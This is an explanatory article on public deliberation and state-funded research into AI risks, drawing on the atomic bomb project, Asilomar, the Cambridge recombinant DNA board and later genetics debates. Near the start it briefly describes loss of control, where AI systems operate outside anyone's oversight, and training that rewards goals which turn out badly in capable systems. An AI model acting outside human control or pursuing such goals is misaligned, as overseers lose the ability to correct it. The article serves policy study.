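# Public deliberation and government-funded research on the risks of AI

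## What the proposals ask for

Public deliberation on artificial intelligence (AI) is organised discussion in which people hear evidence about the technology, exchange reasons and then give a judgement. It differs from a poll, which collects opinions that people already hold, and from a vote, which settles a matter by counting. For decades people have proposed that governments arrange such discussion and fund a large research effort on the dangers and benefits of AI, so that the public has solid evidence to discuss. The proposals draw on the American atomic bomb project of the 1940s, the dispute of the 1970s over recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists combine from different organisms), and the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA.

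### The risks in question

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers using AI for scams, cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary accidents, such as a system that invents facts or writes faulty code. They also include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, mainly lost jobs and a weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves. Bengio and colleagues find solid data on cybersecurity and on harms from AI-generated media, while the case for risks from future systems rests on modelling, laboratory studies and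 theory.

Much of the research that the proposals would fund concerns AI alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. For example, developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, but they want an accurate and helpful assistant, and alignment researchers work on the difference. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023), an essay by a sociologist who studies technological change, explains why the difference could matter a great deal. In training, the system tries something, people rate the output, and whatever earns better ratings stays. Many different goals could earn good ratings in a laboratory, and most of them would turn out badly in a very capable system acting in the world. The essay uses the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose magic helper, told to fill a cauldron, might flood the whole room to make sure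 the cauldron never empties.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect too little work on these risks from the companies that build AI systems. Much of the harm would fall on outsiders, so the companies have less reason to prevent it, and a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Companies also keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests private. Outsiders can hardly check by building a leading model themselves, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary.

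### Research, assessment and deliberation

Proposals about AI often ask for research, assessment and deliberation under one name, but these are three jobs that need different people and end in different products. Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help a novice make a dangerous virus. It needs all three. Research means running experiments to find out how much the model helps. Assessment means working out what all the experiments show when taken together. Deliberation means judging how much danger is acceptable in return for what the same model could do for medicine.

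Research produces new findings and tools. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists priorities that include better tests of AI systems, ways to estimate the risk of losing control, methods for specifying what a system is for, and methods for verifying that it works as specified. Research does not oblige anyone to use its results, so a company can read about a safer training method and keep using its old one unless a law or a contract prevents it.

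Governments can pay for research in several ways. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and does or funds research on their risks. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, is an example. A crash programme is a larger and more urgent research effort that government both pays for and directs towards one stated goal. The Salon essay proposes one, the "San Francisco Project", an international scientific megaproject to solve the technical problem of building safe AI. The essay leaves the form open. Governments might house researchers and computers in a single facility with no outside network connection, give grants to university laboratories, or offer prizes, perhaps as much as a billion dollars for a complete solution. Only the single facility is a crash programme in the full sense, since grants and prizes leave most of the direction to the researchers.

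The phrase "Manhattan Project", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, causes some confusion because it is used for two different projects. In the Salon essay and Politico's *We need a Manhattan Project for AI safety*, another essay from May 2023, it means a crash programme against the dangers of AI. Others use it for a government-backed push to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued against this second project, as Fortune (2025) reported. One can oppose a state race to build such a system and still want the state to pay for safety research. In practice the two may be hard to keep separate, and the Salon essay warns that a safety project that lost its focus would speed up the technology it was supposed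 to make safe.

In a scientific assessment, appointed experts review existing research and summarise it for governments, without running new experiments. The *International AI Safety Report* is the model case. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes the evidence and its gaps but makes no policy recommendations. It is not binding, even on the governments that supported it, and does not necessarily represent their views. If nobody has run an experiment, or a company has run it and kept the result private, the experts can do little more than record the gap. Assessments also go out of date. The 2026 edition, which appeared in February, covers evidence published before December 2025.

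Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". They may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. More research can ease the dilemma, but how long to wait, and at whose risk, depends on values as well as facts. The same researchers observe that AI companies now often decide this implicitly through their own policies, though some regulators name risks they will not accept.

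The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes deliberation from several activities that look similar. In a debate people try to win, in bargaining they trade concessions, and in dialogue they seek mutual understanding without having to reach a decision. At a typical town hall meeting, people state opinions without first having to learn anything or listen to anyone. In deliberation, people weigh evidence and look for proposals that a large share of the group can at least live with. Their recommendation is usually advisory. The OECD notes that even where citizens have helped to set the agenda, the public authority often keeps the final decision.

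The three jobs can inform one another. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out options drawn from interviews and workshops in mid-2024. In one design, citizens review scientific reports on AI and the results of AI summits. Once experts had explained what the evidence shows, citizens would say what they think should follow from it.

### Who takes part

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who meet over several days, question experts and write recommendations. Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* mentions a small one in Belgium. In early 2024, as part of the country's presidency of the European Union, 60 randomly selected people spent three weekends learning about AI and discussing its future in Europe.

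The lottery is called sortition, and organisers usually adjust it so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. The OECD's guidelines on citizen participation recommend doing this in two stages. The authority first sends between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to a random sample of the population, then draws from those who accept to match the make-up of the community. For example, a city might invite 10,000 residents, get 500 acceptances and draw 60 of those people to match its census. The method is slow and expensive, and few people get to take part. Another weakness is that everyone in the second draw has volunteered. Organisers can correct for age or schooling, but they can hardly correct for interest in politics or trust in government if they never measured them.

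In a public consultation, a government openly invites comments, so participants are self-selected rather than chosen by lot. In 2023, Australia's industry department invited comments on a discussion paper about responsible AI and received 510 submissions, according to *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), a comparison of consultations in three countries. The OECD also uses the term for surveys, focus groups and invited round tables, but open calls have a distinctive bias. Research the OECD cites found that they draw disproportionately older, male, well-educated, affluent, white and urban participants. Writing a submission also takes time and staff, which favours established organisations over ordinary citizens.

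A stakeholder meeting is a discussion among invited representatives of organisations with an interest in the issue, such as companies, unions, universities and campaign groups. The Australian consultation included three ministerial round tables, with 64 participants in total. These seem to have been stakeholder meetings, but Aaronson and Moreno could not verify who attended because the department released no details. Such a meeting can supply expertise that a randomly selected group lacks, but it cannot show what the public would think after hearing the evidence, because nobody attends as a member of the public.

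### Four questions to ask of each case

Schemes with the same name can differ widely in what they allow people to do. Four questions help to compare them: who pays, who chooses the participants, what the participants may question, and who must respond to their findings.

The money may come from a government, a company, a charity or the technology programme itself. The Human Genome Project's American funders set aside part of the project's own budget for research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. Funders do not automatically control the result. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute serve in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, and the British Crown owns the copyright, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it, and the writers decided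 which of the reviewers' comments to use.

Governments and international organisations nominated the advisory panel for that same assessment, while a lottery picks the members of a citizens' assembly. Somebody also has to choose the experts who brief the assembly, and that choice can bias the discussion even when the lottery was fair. Aaronson and Moreno warn that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it, and who often have a direct interest in how governments regulate it. People also disagree about whether particular communities, such as religious ones, should have their own place.

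Organisers usually decide what participants may question before anyone arrives, so this decision is easy to overlook. They may let people discuss only the means (how a hospital should label a diagnosis that a machine has made) or also whether to use the technology at all. The OECD observes that in consultations, governments usually define the issue and set the questions. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in participatory AI projects, where people typically join for a single phase, after others have fixed the objectives and constraints. The OECD advises authorities to define a precise problem because a group with a clear task does better work, which is a good reason for narrow questions. But a precise, neutrally worded question can still leave out the choice that people care about most.

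Finally, the proposals ask governments to respond to the public's recommendations. The OECD's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* say that the authority commissioning a process should publicly commit to responding to the recommendations or acting on them. The OECD's guide to running an assembly goes further and says the authority should respond to each recommendation and give its reasons. Without such a commitment, a government can collect opinions and ignore them. *The Right to AI* (2025) notes that critics call this "participation-washing". Aaronson and Moreno measure the strength of the commitment on the International Association for Public Participation's five-level scale: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. The government's promise ranges from only keeping people informed at the lowest level to carrying out whatever they decide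 at the highest.

Few cases come near the top of that scale, but one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, came fairly close. In 1976 a local review board there began to examine recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that the board worked under the threat of a complete ban on the research if it could not agree on rules acceptable to the city council. So whether to allow the work at all stayed open, and an elected body had to respond. In February 1977 the council adopted an ordinance that made rules for the research binding within the city.

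## The atomic bomb project and the recombinant DNA debate, 1939 to 1977

People debating how to govern AI most often cite the atomic bomb project and the recombinant DNA dispute as precedents. Both began when scientists saw a danger in their own field and tried to deal with it among themselves.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium nucleus in two. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been looking for such a reaction since 1933 and feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb.

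In early 1939 Szilard asked colleagues at Columbia University to keep fission results to themselves. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, replied "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Szilard later said both men had wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

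By the end of March Szilard and his friends had a fairly practical plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, to record who had found what first, but the journals would not print them until it seemed safe. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a group in Washington promised to join, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to follow the majority at Columbia.

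Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris refused to keep its results secret. Szilard had written to Joliot on 2 February that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on anything. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed the idea had been dropped. Joliot also disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he could tell, two refugees were running. He thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and his team needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power. In April 1939 the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Their figure was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart credits the paper with setting off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

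A second attempt succeeded in mid-1940, as German troops were overrunning France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to let a committee of physicists see papers on fission before publication. Within weeks the committee had stopped the publication of sensitive results in the United States, without any help from the government. Fermi's group had also agreed by then to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough of the rare substitute they chose. Weart thinks that reading Fermi's figure might conceivably have led them to change the course of the war. *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, did not publish the withheld papers until 1946, according to APS News (2024).

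The silence hid important details of how to build a bomb, but attentive readers could infer from it that the Americans thought the subject important enough to keep secret. The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser write in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission had become scarce in *Physical Review*. They took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious prospect and pressed Moscow harder to act. This probably happened after Breit's censorship began, since American journals had printed nearly everything until then.

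Weart cautiously concludes that scientists can censor themselves if the danger is deadly enough, and that doing so late may be far better than never. But it took a world war to persuade the physicists, in a field where nearly all important American papers passed through one editor's office.

### The size of the Manhattan Project

In January 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt tentatively approved building an atomic bomb. In June the government brought its scattered research groups together in the Manhattan Project, which the Army ran. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for Congress, compares the Manhattan Project's cost with that of the programme that landed Americans on the Moon.

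| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Years of funding | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Cost in dollars of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of national output in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

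The bomb cost about fifteen times the first estimate, though that estimate only covered spending to 1944. The project employed 125,310 people at its peak, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Turnover was constant, and at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, a fifth of the construction workforce was replaced every month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or roughly one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

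Few of them were doing research. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion the government had spent by the end of 1945. About 80 per cent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them, took 4 per cent, and a separate budget line for research and development took 4 per cent. The basic physics had been done earlier and had cost little. Weart notes that by the spring of 1940 two physicists in Britain had worked out that it was possible to isolate enough of the right kind of uranium for an explosion.

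This weakens the analogy with the "Manhattan Project for AI safety" that some essayists called for in 2023. Money and urgency can speed up construction once people know roughly what to build, but nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe. Stine points to two further advantages of the bomb and Moon programmes, which each had one concrete goal and the government as the customer. American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell. It cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than either the bomb or the Moon programme, and has a poorer reputation. AI safety research looks more like the energy case, since private companies would have to adopt the results.

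### Secrecy during and after the war

General Leslie Groves, who managed the Manhattan Project, limited how much any one person knew about the whole, a policy called compartmentalisation. According to Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, most of the workers did not know that they were helping to build a new kind of bomb. Congress knew little more. The Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions or visiting the sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding even though, by Groves's account, they knew nothing about the work. The Manhattan Project is therefore a precedent for large-scale government funding, but not for public deliberation.

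The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 moved control of nuclear work from the military to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. It also made much of the wartime secrecy permanent. Whole categories of nuclear information became "born secret", meaning they were classified by default until officials reviewed and released them. The government also kept a monopoly on the materials needed for a chain reaction, so private companies could not build nuclear power stations. Congress loosened some of these rules in 1954.

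Civilian control was partly a victory for the Federation of Atomic Scientists, a group that physicists and engineers had formed after the war to lobby lawmakers. The FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which investigated alleged communists, soon smeared several of the group's members with selective leaks. Officials often refused to show the members' lawyers the relevant information, saying it was secret. In a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*, edited by Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza (2025), Aidinoff and Kaiser write that anti-communist investigations in the decade after the war hit young nuclear physicists harder than people in any other academic discipline. Even J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped lead the wartime programme, had to defend himself before a security board in 1954.

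The two historians add that overzealous secrecy arguably accelerated the arms race. Their evidence is thin. Secrecy strained relations with Britain and did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs within a few years. But spies had helped the Soviet programme, which is not really an example of too much secrecy. The historians have much better support for their other charge, that classification gave officials a way to silence critics.

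### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other researchers feared that altered bacteria might escape and infect laboratory workers, and persuaded Berg to stop.

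In 1974 Berg, David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several colleagues published an open letter in three leading journals. They asked scientists everywhere to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and most biologists complied. This was a larger request than Szilard's, since he had only asked physicists not to publish.

About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Nearly all were researchers in the life sciences, with a few lawyers, physicians and journalists. They mainly discussed under what conditions the work should go ahead, and decided to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included physical precautions, such as protective hoods and restricted access, and biological ones, such as using strains of bacteria that could hardly survive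 outside a laboratory. The participants advised against a few kinds of experiment altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, the least strict, to P4. They bound only researchers who received NIH money, so a private company could ignore them.

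### How the Cambridge board worked

Harvard University meanwhile wanted to build a P3 laboratory. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the university announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper in February 1976, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. But some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the plan, and in June a local weekly ran a cover story about it. After one of his secretaries noticed the article, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had often picked fights with Harvard, called a hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines.

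The city council held a second hearing on 7 July. It then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, according to *Current Opinion*, an account from the time by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had campaigned on the issue. Scheffler describes the moratorium as covering all recombinant DNA work. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

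James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the members and explained his reasoning in a City of Cambridge letter of August 1976. He rejected a suggested mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists, which others wanted, because scientists themselves disagreed about the danger and it would be hard to find experts who had not already taken a side. He instead appointed residents "from different walks of life", including a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun from a hospital board, a businessman and former mayor, and a member of a neighbourhood committee. The city's health commissioner took the chair at first. None of the members had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. Accounts of the board's size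 range from seven to nine members.

Sullivan picked the board's members himself, so it was not a citizens' assembly in the modern sense. He could probably have chosen people likely to give the answer he wanted, but there is little sign that he did. Scheffler names Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist close to Science for the People, as one of the members, so the critics of the research had at least one sympathetic member on the board.

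Sullivan asked the board a fairly narrow question, whether research at the P3 level could harm public health in Cambridge. The board could hire scientific consultants with his approval, ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory plans, and take questions from residents. The members met twice a week for about four months. Harvard and MIT scientists explained their work to them, and on other evenings the board held public debates between people with competing safety proposals. Cambridge Day compares the board to a jury hearing both sides. In its report, the board said that the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering lay outside its task. It therefore judged whether the research was safe enough for Cambridge and did not consider whether people should alter genes in this way at all, a question that American church leaders pressed in 1980.

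In December 1976 the members agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead with extra safeguards. The Harvard Crimson reported that scientists who disagreed about the research praised the board's work. When the proposals reached the council on 7 February 1977, Vellucci tried to replace them with a complete ban. He lost and then voted with everyone else, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, and the ordinance passed 9–0.

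The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) took over the NIH guidelines and applied them to everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. Its main additions were these:

- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train its laboratory staff.
- Its internal safety committee had to include a technician and a member of the public whom the city's health board had approved.
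- P3 experiments had to use bacteria that the NIH had certified as weakened to a set standard.
- Researchers had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to check, as far as they could, whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' bodies, and report any unusual illness to the city.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and visit laboratories.
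- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

Cambridge also banned any research that the NIH considered too dangerous for a P3 laboratory. Several other places, including Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and San Diego, debated their own rules, and Ann Arbor started before Cambridge.

### What self-policing achieved

Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that the biologists' self-policing was a small part of a much larger process, and that responsible governance came from negotiation with people outside science. This fairly describes who made the decision in Cambridge, but it understates what the scientists contributed. They had warned of the risks before anyone was hurt. The ordinance also relies on their system for ranking experiments, which nine councillors and a part-time board could hardly have written.

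The claim is weaker for the rest of the country. Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA, and Scheffler notes that oversight remained within the scientific community. Twenty years after Asilomar, two of its organisers, Berg and Maxine Singer, counted this as a success. They argued that scientists had avoided restrictive legislation by being open about the risks and agreeing on rules, and that the research had then transformed biology. In the introduction to their book, which includes Aidinoff and Kaiser's chapter, Jamieson and colleagues also write approvingly that Asilomar confirmed the importance of transparency and self-regulation among scientists.

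Whether avoiding legislation was a success depends on what the legislation would have contained. Botelho (2019) notes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* that scholars who study science and society have long criticised Asilomar as insular. Science for the People made the same criticism at the time in an open letter to the participants. In 1976 its members at MIT surveyed 150 technicians, students and others in the laboratories, and drew attention to practical problems such as poor training and a lack of clean places to eat. The Cambridge ordinance addressed some of these problems with rules on training and workers' health. The national system also went beyond self-policing, since the NIH could use its grants to enforce the guidelines.

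Neither approach faced a hard test. A 1978 government report concluded that the hazard to the general public was so small as to be of no practical consequence. If that is right, Cambridge and Asilomar show how people can agree on precautions under uncertainty, but they provide little evidence of whether such precautions would prevent a serious accident.

### The ordinance and the biotechnology industry

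Cambridge later became the centre of the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that this happened quickly once the ordinance was in place, and that public participation was essential for building trust. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, likewise argue that the strict rules unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment that anchored the industry.

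The timing fits this story less well than it first appears. After the ordinance passed, Baltimore complained that Cambridge forbade research that the NIH allowed. Biogen, the first biotechnology company to choose the city, did so only in 1980. Scheffler found that by then another ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules, and the Biohazards Committee had lost too many members to enforce them. McKibben reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (1980) that the review board had been dormant from 1977 until the council revived it in November 1980 to look at commercial production.

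Biogen's internal documents, which Scheffler quotes, are the best evidence on cause and effect. The company's American advisers insisted on a site near MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge. But Biogen also looked at neighbouring cities and found them risky. One executive wrote that the battle "has been fought" in Cambridge, while the surrounding communities remained uncertain. The company then worked with the city to restore the rules and extend them to manufacturing, and the council passed a new version in April 1981.

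Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first chose a building in neighboring Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA ordinance. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the city seemed ready to consider a ban, and the firm gave up on the building. It then opened a laboratory in Boston, where it met more opposition, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Banks and landlords later asked Cambridge for proof that a company had been through the city's approval process before they would lend or lease to it. From the 1990s, the industry's association encouraged other towns to copy the Cambridge rules.

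California is a counterexample. Genentech and Cetus, two of the earliest biotechnology companies, chose sites there partly to avoid local regulation, and the industry still grew. Cambridge also had advantages unrelated to the ordinance. It had a large empty site that the city had cleared for a NASA centre that never came, and a new state limit on property taxes gave it a strong reason to attract business. David Clem, a developer, was willing to build laboratories there for young companies. The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023) calls him the largest developer of biotechnology research property east of the Mississippi.

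On balance, the ordinance seems to have helped Cambridge win companies that might otherwise have settled a few miles away, though the universities were a much bigger reason for them to be in the area at all. Companies and lenders valued the rules mainly because they were settled, and a council can settle rules without asking a citizens' board. The board's debates may have made the rules easier for residents to accept, but that effect is hard to separate from the appeal of jobs and tax revenue. When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no residents came to object. By then Vellucci, the mayor who had once wanted a total ban, had changed his mind too. According to the Genetics Institute's chief executive, Vellucci warned him privately that he would "roast" him at the public hearing, but told him not to worry, because he wanted the company in Cambridge.

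## Churches, ethics commissions and organised public debate on genetics, 1980 to 2003

In 1980 American religious leaders asked the federal government to consider whether people should alter genes at all, a question the Cambridge board had set aside.

### The letter of 1980

In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a living organism, in this case a bacterium engineered to break down oil. Within days the heads of the United States Catholic Conference, the Synagogue Council of America and the mainly Protestant National Council of Churches wrote a joint letter on genetic engineering. *Splicing Life* (1982), the President's Commission study that followed, includes the letter's full text.

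The three leaders accepted that engineered organisms might cure diseases or clean up oil spills. But unlike a dangerous chemical, which a regulator can ban, an organism that reproduces by itself may be impossible to recall. They doubted that companies would put the public interest before profit, and they feared that some people would use genetics to "correct" others to suit their own idea of humanity. They wanted President Jimmy Carter to let representatives of a broad range of American society consider the matter and advise the government, but they did not ask for a ban. They also wanted Congress to revise the patent laws and the United Nations to help draw up international guidelines.

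The commission already existed when the religious leaders sent their letter, and several of its members had served since August 1979. *Gene splicing*, a January 1983 commentary in the Christian Science Monitor, wrongly states that Carter created the commission in response to the letter. The commission's job was to study ethical problems in medicine and medical research. Its chairman, Morris Abram, explained in his letter of transmittal that genetic engineering was outside the work Congress had assigned. The religious leaders' letter had prompted the study, the President's science adviser had urged it, and the commission's statute allowed it to add subjects.

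The commission first surveyed the government and found that at least 15 federal agencies had an actual or potential role in genetic engineering. These agencies dealt with health, the environment or commerce, and none was responsible for examining the whole field. The commissioners concluded that the religious leaders' complaint about oversight was well founded. They left out laboratory accidents, which other bodies were already studying, and concentrated on the use of gene splicing in human beings.

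When the report appeared, seven of the eleven commissioners were physicians, so the commission did not quite represent the broad range of society that the letter had requested. But it had 20 outside advisers, including David Baltimore and Maxine Singer, two of the biologists who had called for caution in the 1970s, and Sheldon Krimsky of the Cambridge board. It also recruited a separate group of theologians.

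### "Playing God"

The religious leaders had warned about "those who would play God". The commission asked their three organisations to name scholars who could explain whether the phrase reflected any specifically theological objection. Seymour Siegel of the Jewish Theological Seminary represented the Synagogue Council, although he was also a commissioner. A dozen other religious scholars added comments.

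None of the three appointed scholars argued that gene splicing was wrong in itself. They described human beings as in some sense co-creators with God. In their view, people have a duty to use their abilities for human benefit and must answer for misusing them. Pope John Paul II took a similar view in October 1982, when he supported gene splicing to help people with chromosomal diseases but condemned experiments on human embryos.

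The commissioners then considered what "playing God" might mean. They thought the phrase made most sense as a warning that people know too little to foresee the effects of what they are doing. On this reading, gene splicing is not wrong in itself, though particular uses may be wrong because of their consequences. They saw problems with three other readings. The phrase might express awe that people were coming to understand how life works, but that is not an objection to gene splicing. It might mean that scientists were interfering with nature, but prescribing glasses does that too. Or it might mean that they were crossing the barriers between species, but farmers had long done so by breeding mules from horses and donkeys.

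They left open whether making a partly human creature would be wrong regardless of the consequences. They thought this question deserved serious study, but they did not expect anyone to be able to make one in the foreseeable future.

The argument works well against the claim that gene splicing is unnatural, but less well against objections that are about neither nature nor risk, such as the belief that parents should accept a child as a gift and not design one. The example of the mule does not answer that objection. The commission did discuss how genetic engineering might change parents' duties, but in the part of the report about consequences.

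The commission found no reason to stop the research. It advised particular care with attempts to enhance healthy people and with changes to the germline, meaning eggs, sperm and early embryos, because descendants would inherit those changes. It also proposed several forms of continuing oversight, including a Genetic Engineering Commission of 11 to 15 people from outside government, possibly with a majority of non-scientists. The commissioners wanted any oversight body to be independent of the NIH, which paid for most of the research. Federal agencies would have to publish the body's recommendations, accept or reject each one, and explain why.

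That last idea would have given the public's advisers a right to an answer, which few later schemes did. But the government never set up the proposed commission. The NIH, the main funder, remained responsible for oversight when one of its existing committees took on the review of human gene therapy in the mid-1980s.

### The germline resolution of 1983

In June 1983 a much larger group of religious leaders signed a resolution calling on Congress to ban genetic engineering of human germline cells (Christianity Today, *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering*). Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology and co-author of *Who Should Play God?*, drafted the resolution and recruited the signatories. They ranged from Jerry Falwell of the conservative Moral Majority to Jim Wallis of the left-leaning Christian magazine *Sojourners*. Hilts (1983), in *Clergymen Ask Ban on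 Efforts To Alter Genes*, counted about 75 signatories, including 22 Catholic bishops.

Rifkin argued that if doctors could alter genes to cure diabetes, they could go on to short sight and left-handedness, with no logical stopping point. Alexander Capron, who had directed the President's Commission's staff, called the resolution misguided because it lumped nearly ready treatments together with distant possibilities. Baltimore accused the clergy of being willing to let future children suffer, although he agreed with much of their technical case and favoured a commission to watch over the field.

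The signatories did not agree among themselves either. When Hilts asked them about it, the president of the Southern Baptist Convention said that people should stay out of gene engineering altogether, but a leading Conservative rabbi and the Moral Majority's spokesman both said they would accept it to cure disease. The head of the Episcopal Church described the resolution as a way to start a national discussion. The resolution was therefore good evidence that religious leaders were worried, but not of what they wanted done. People can sign a petition that someone else has written without first discussing it with each other.

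### Evans on ends and means

The religious leaders' question about purposes turned into a discussion of risks and benefits. In *Playing God?* (2001), the sociologist John H. Evans blamed this shift on the structure of the debate, particularly the government's growing role as its audience.

Evans systematically analysed writing about human genetic engineering from 1958 to 1995. He also studied documents and interviews from two commissions, one governmental and one belonging to the United Methodist Church. He traced who cited whom, which helps show which writers others thought worth answering.

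His main distinction is between "thick" and "thin" debate. In a thick debate, people argue about ends and means together, asking whether a technique is consistent with their ultimate values. In a thin debate, they take a few ends for granted and ask only which means best achieve them. For example, if doctors could alter an embryo's genes to prevent sickle-cell disease, people in a thin debate would compare the risks and benefits with those of other treatments. In a thick debate, they might also ask whether parents should select their children's traits, or whether medicine should try to improve the human species.

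Evans argues that the change from thick to thin resulted from professions competing for authority. In the 1950s and 1960s scientists discussed large goals, including improving humanity. In the mid-1960s theologians objected to those goals and attracted public attention, and legislators began to consider restrictions. *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?* (Wolpe, 2003) recounts that the scientists then narrowed their stated aim to relieving suffering. They lobbied against regulation and steered the issue towards advisory commissions, which had little power.

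These commissions needed a kind of ethics that officials could use. In 1972 Americans learned that the Public Health Service had left poor black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for 40 years to study the disease. Congress responded in 1974 by creating a commission on research with human subjects and telling it to identify basic ethical principles. Its Belmont Report named three: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good) and justice. Later writers turned these into four, adding non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and recasting respect for persons as autonomy. Researchers with federal grants had to follow rules based on the principles, so people at hospitals and universities across the country learned to argue in these terms.

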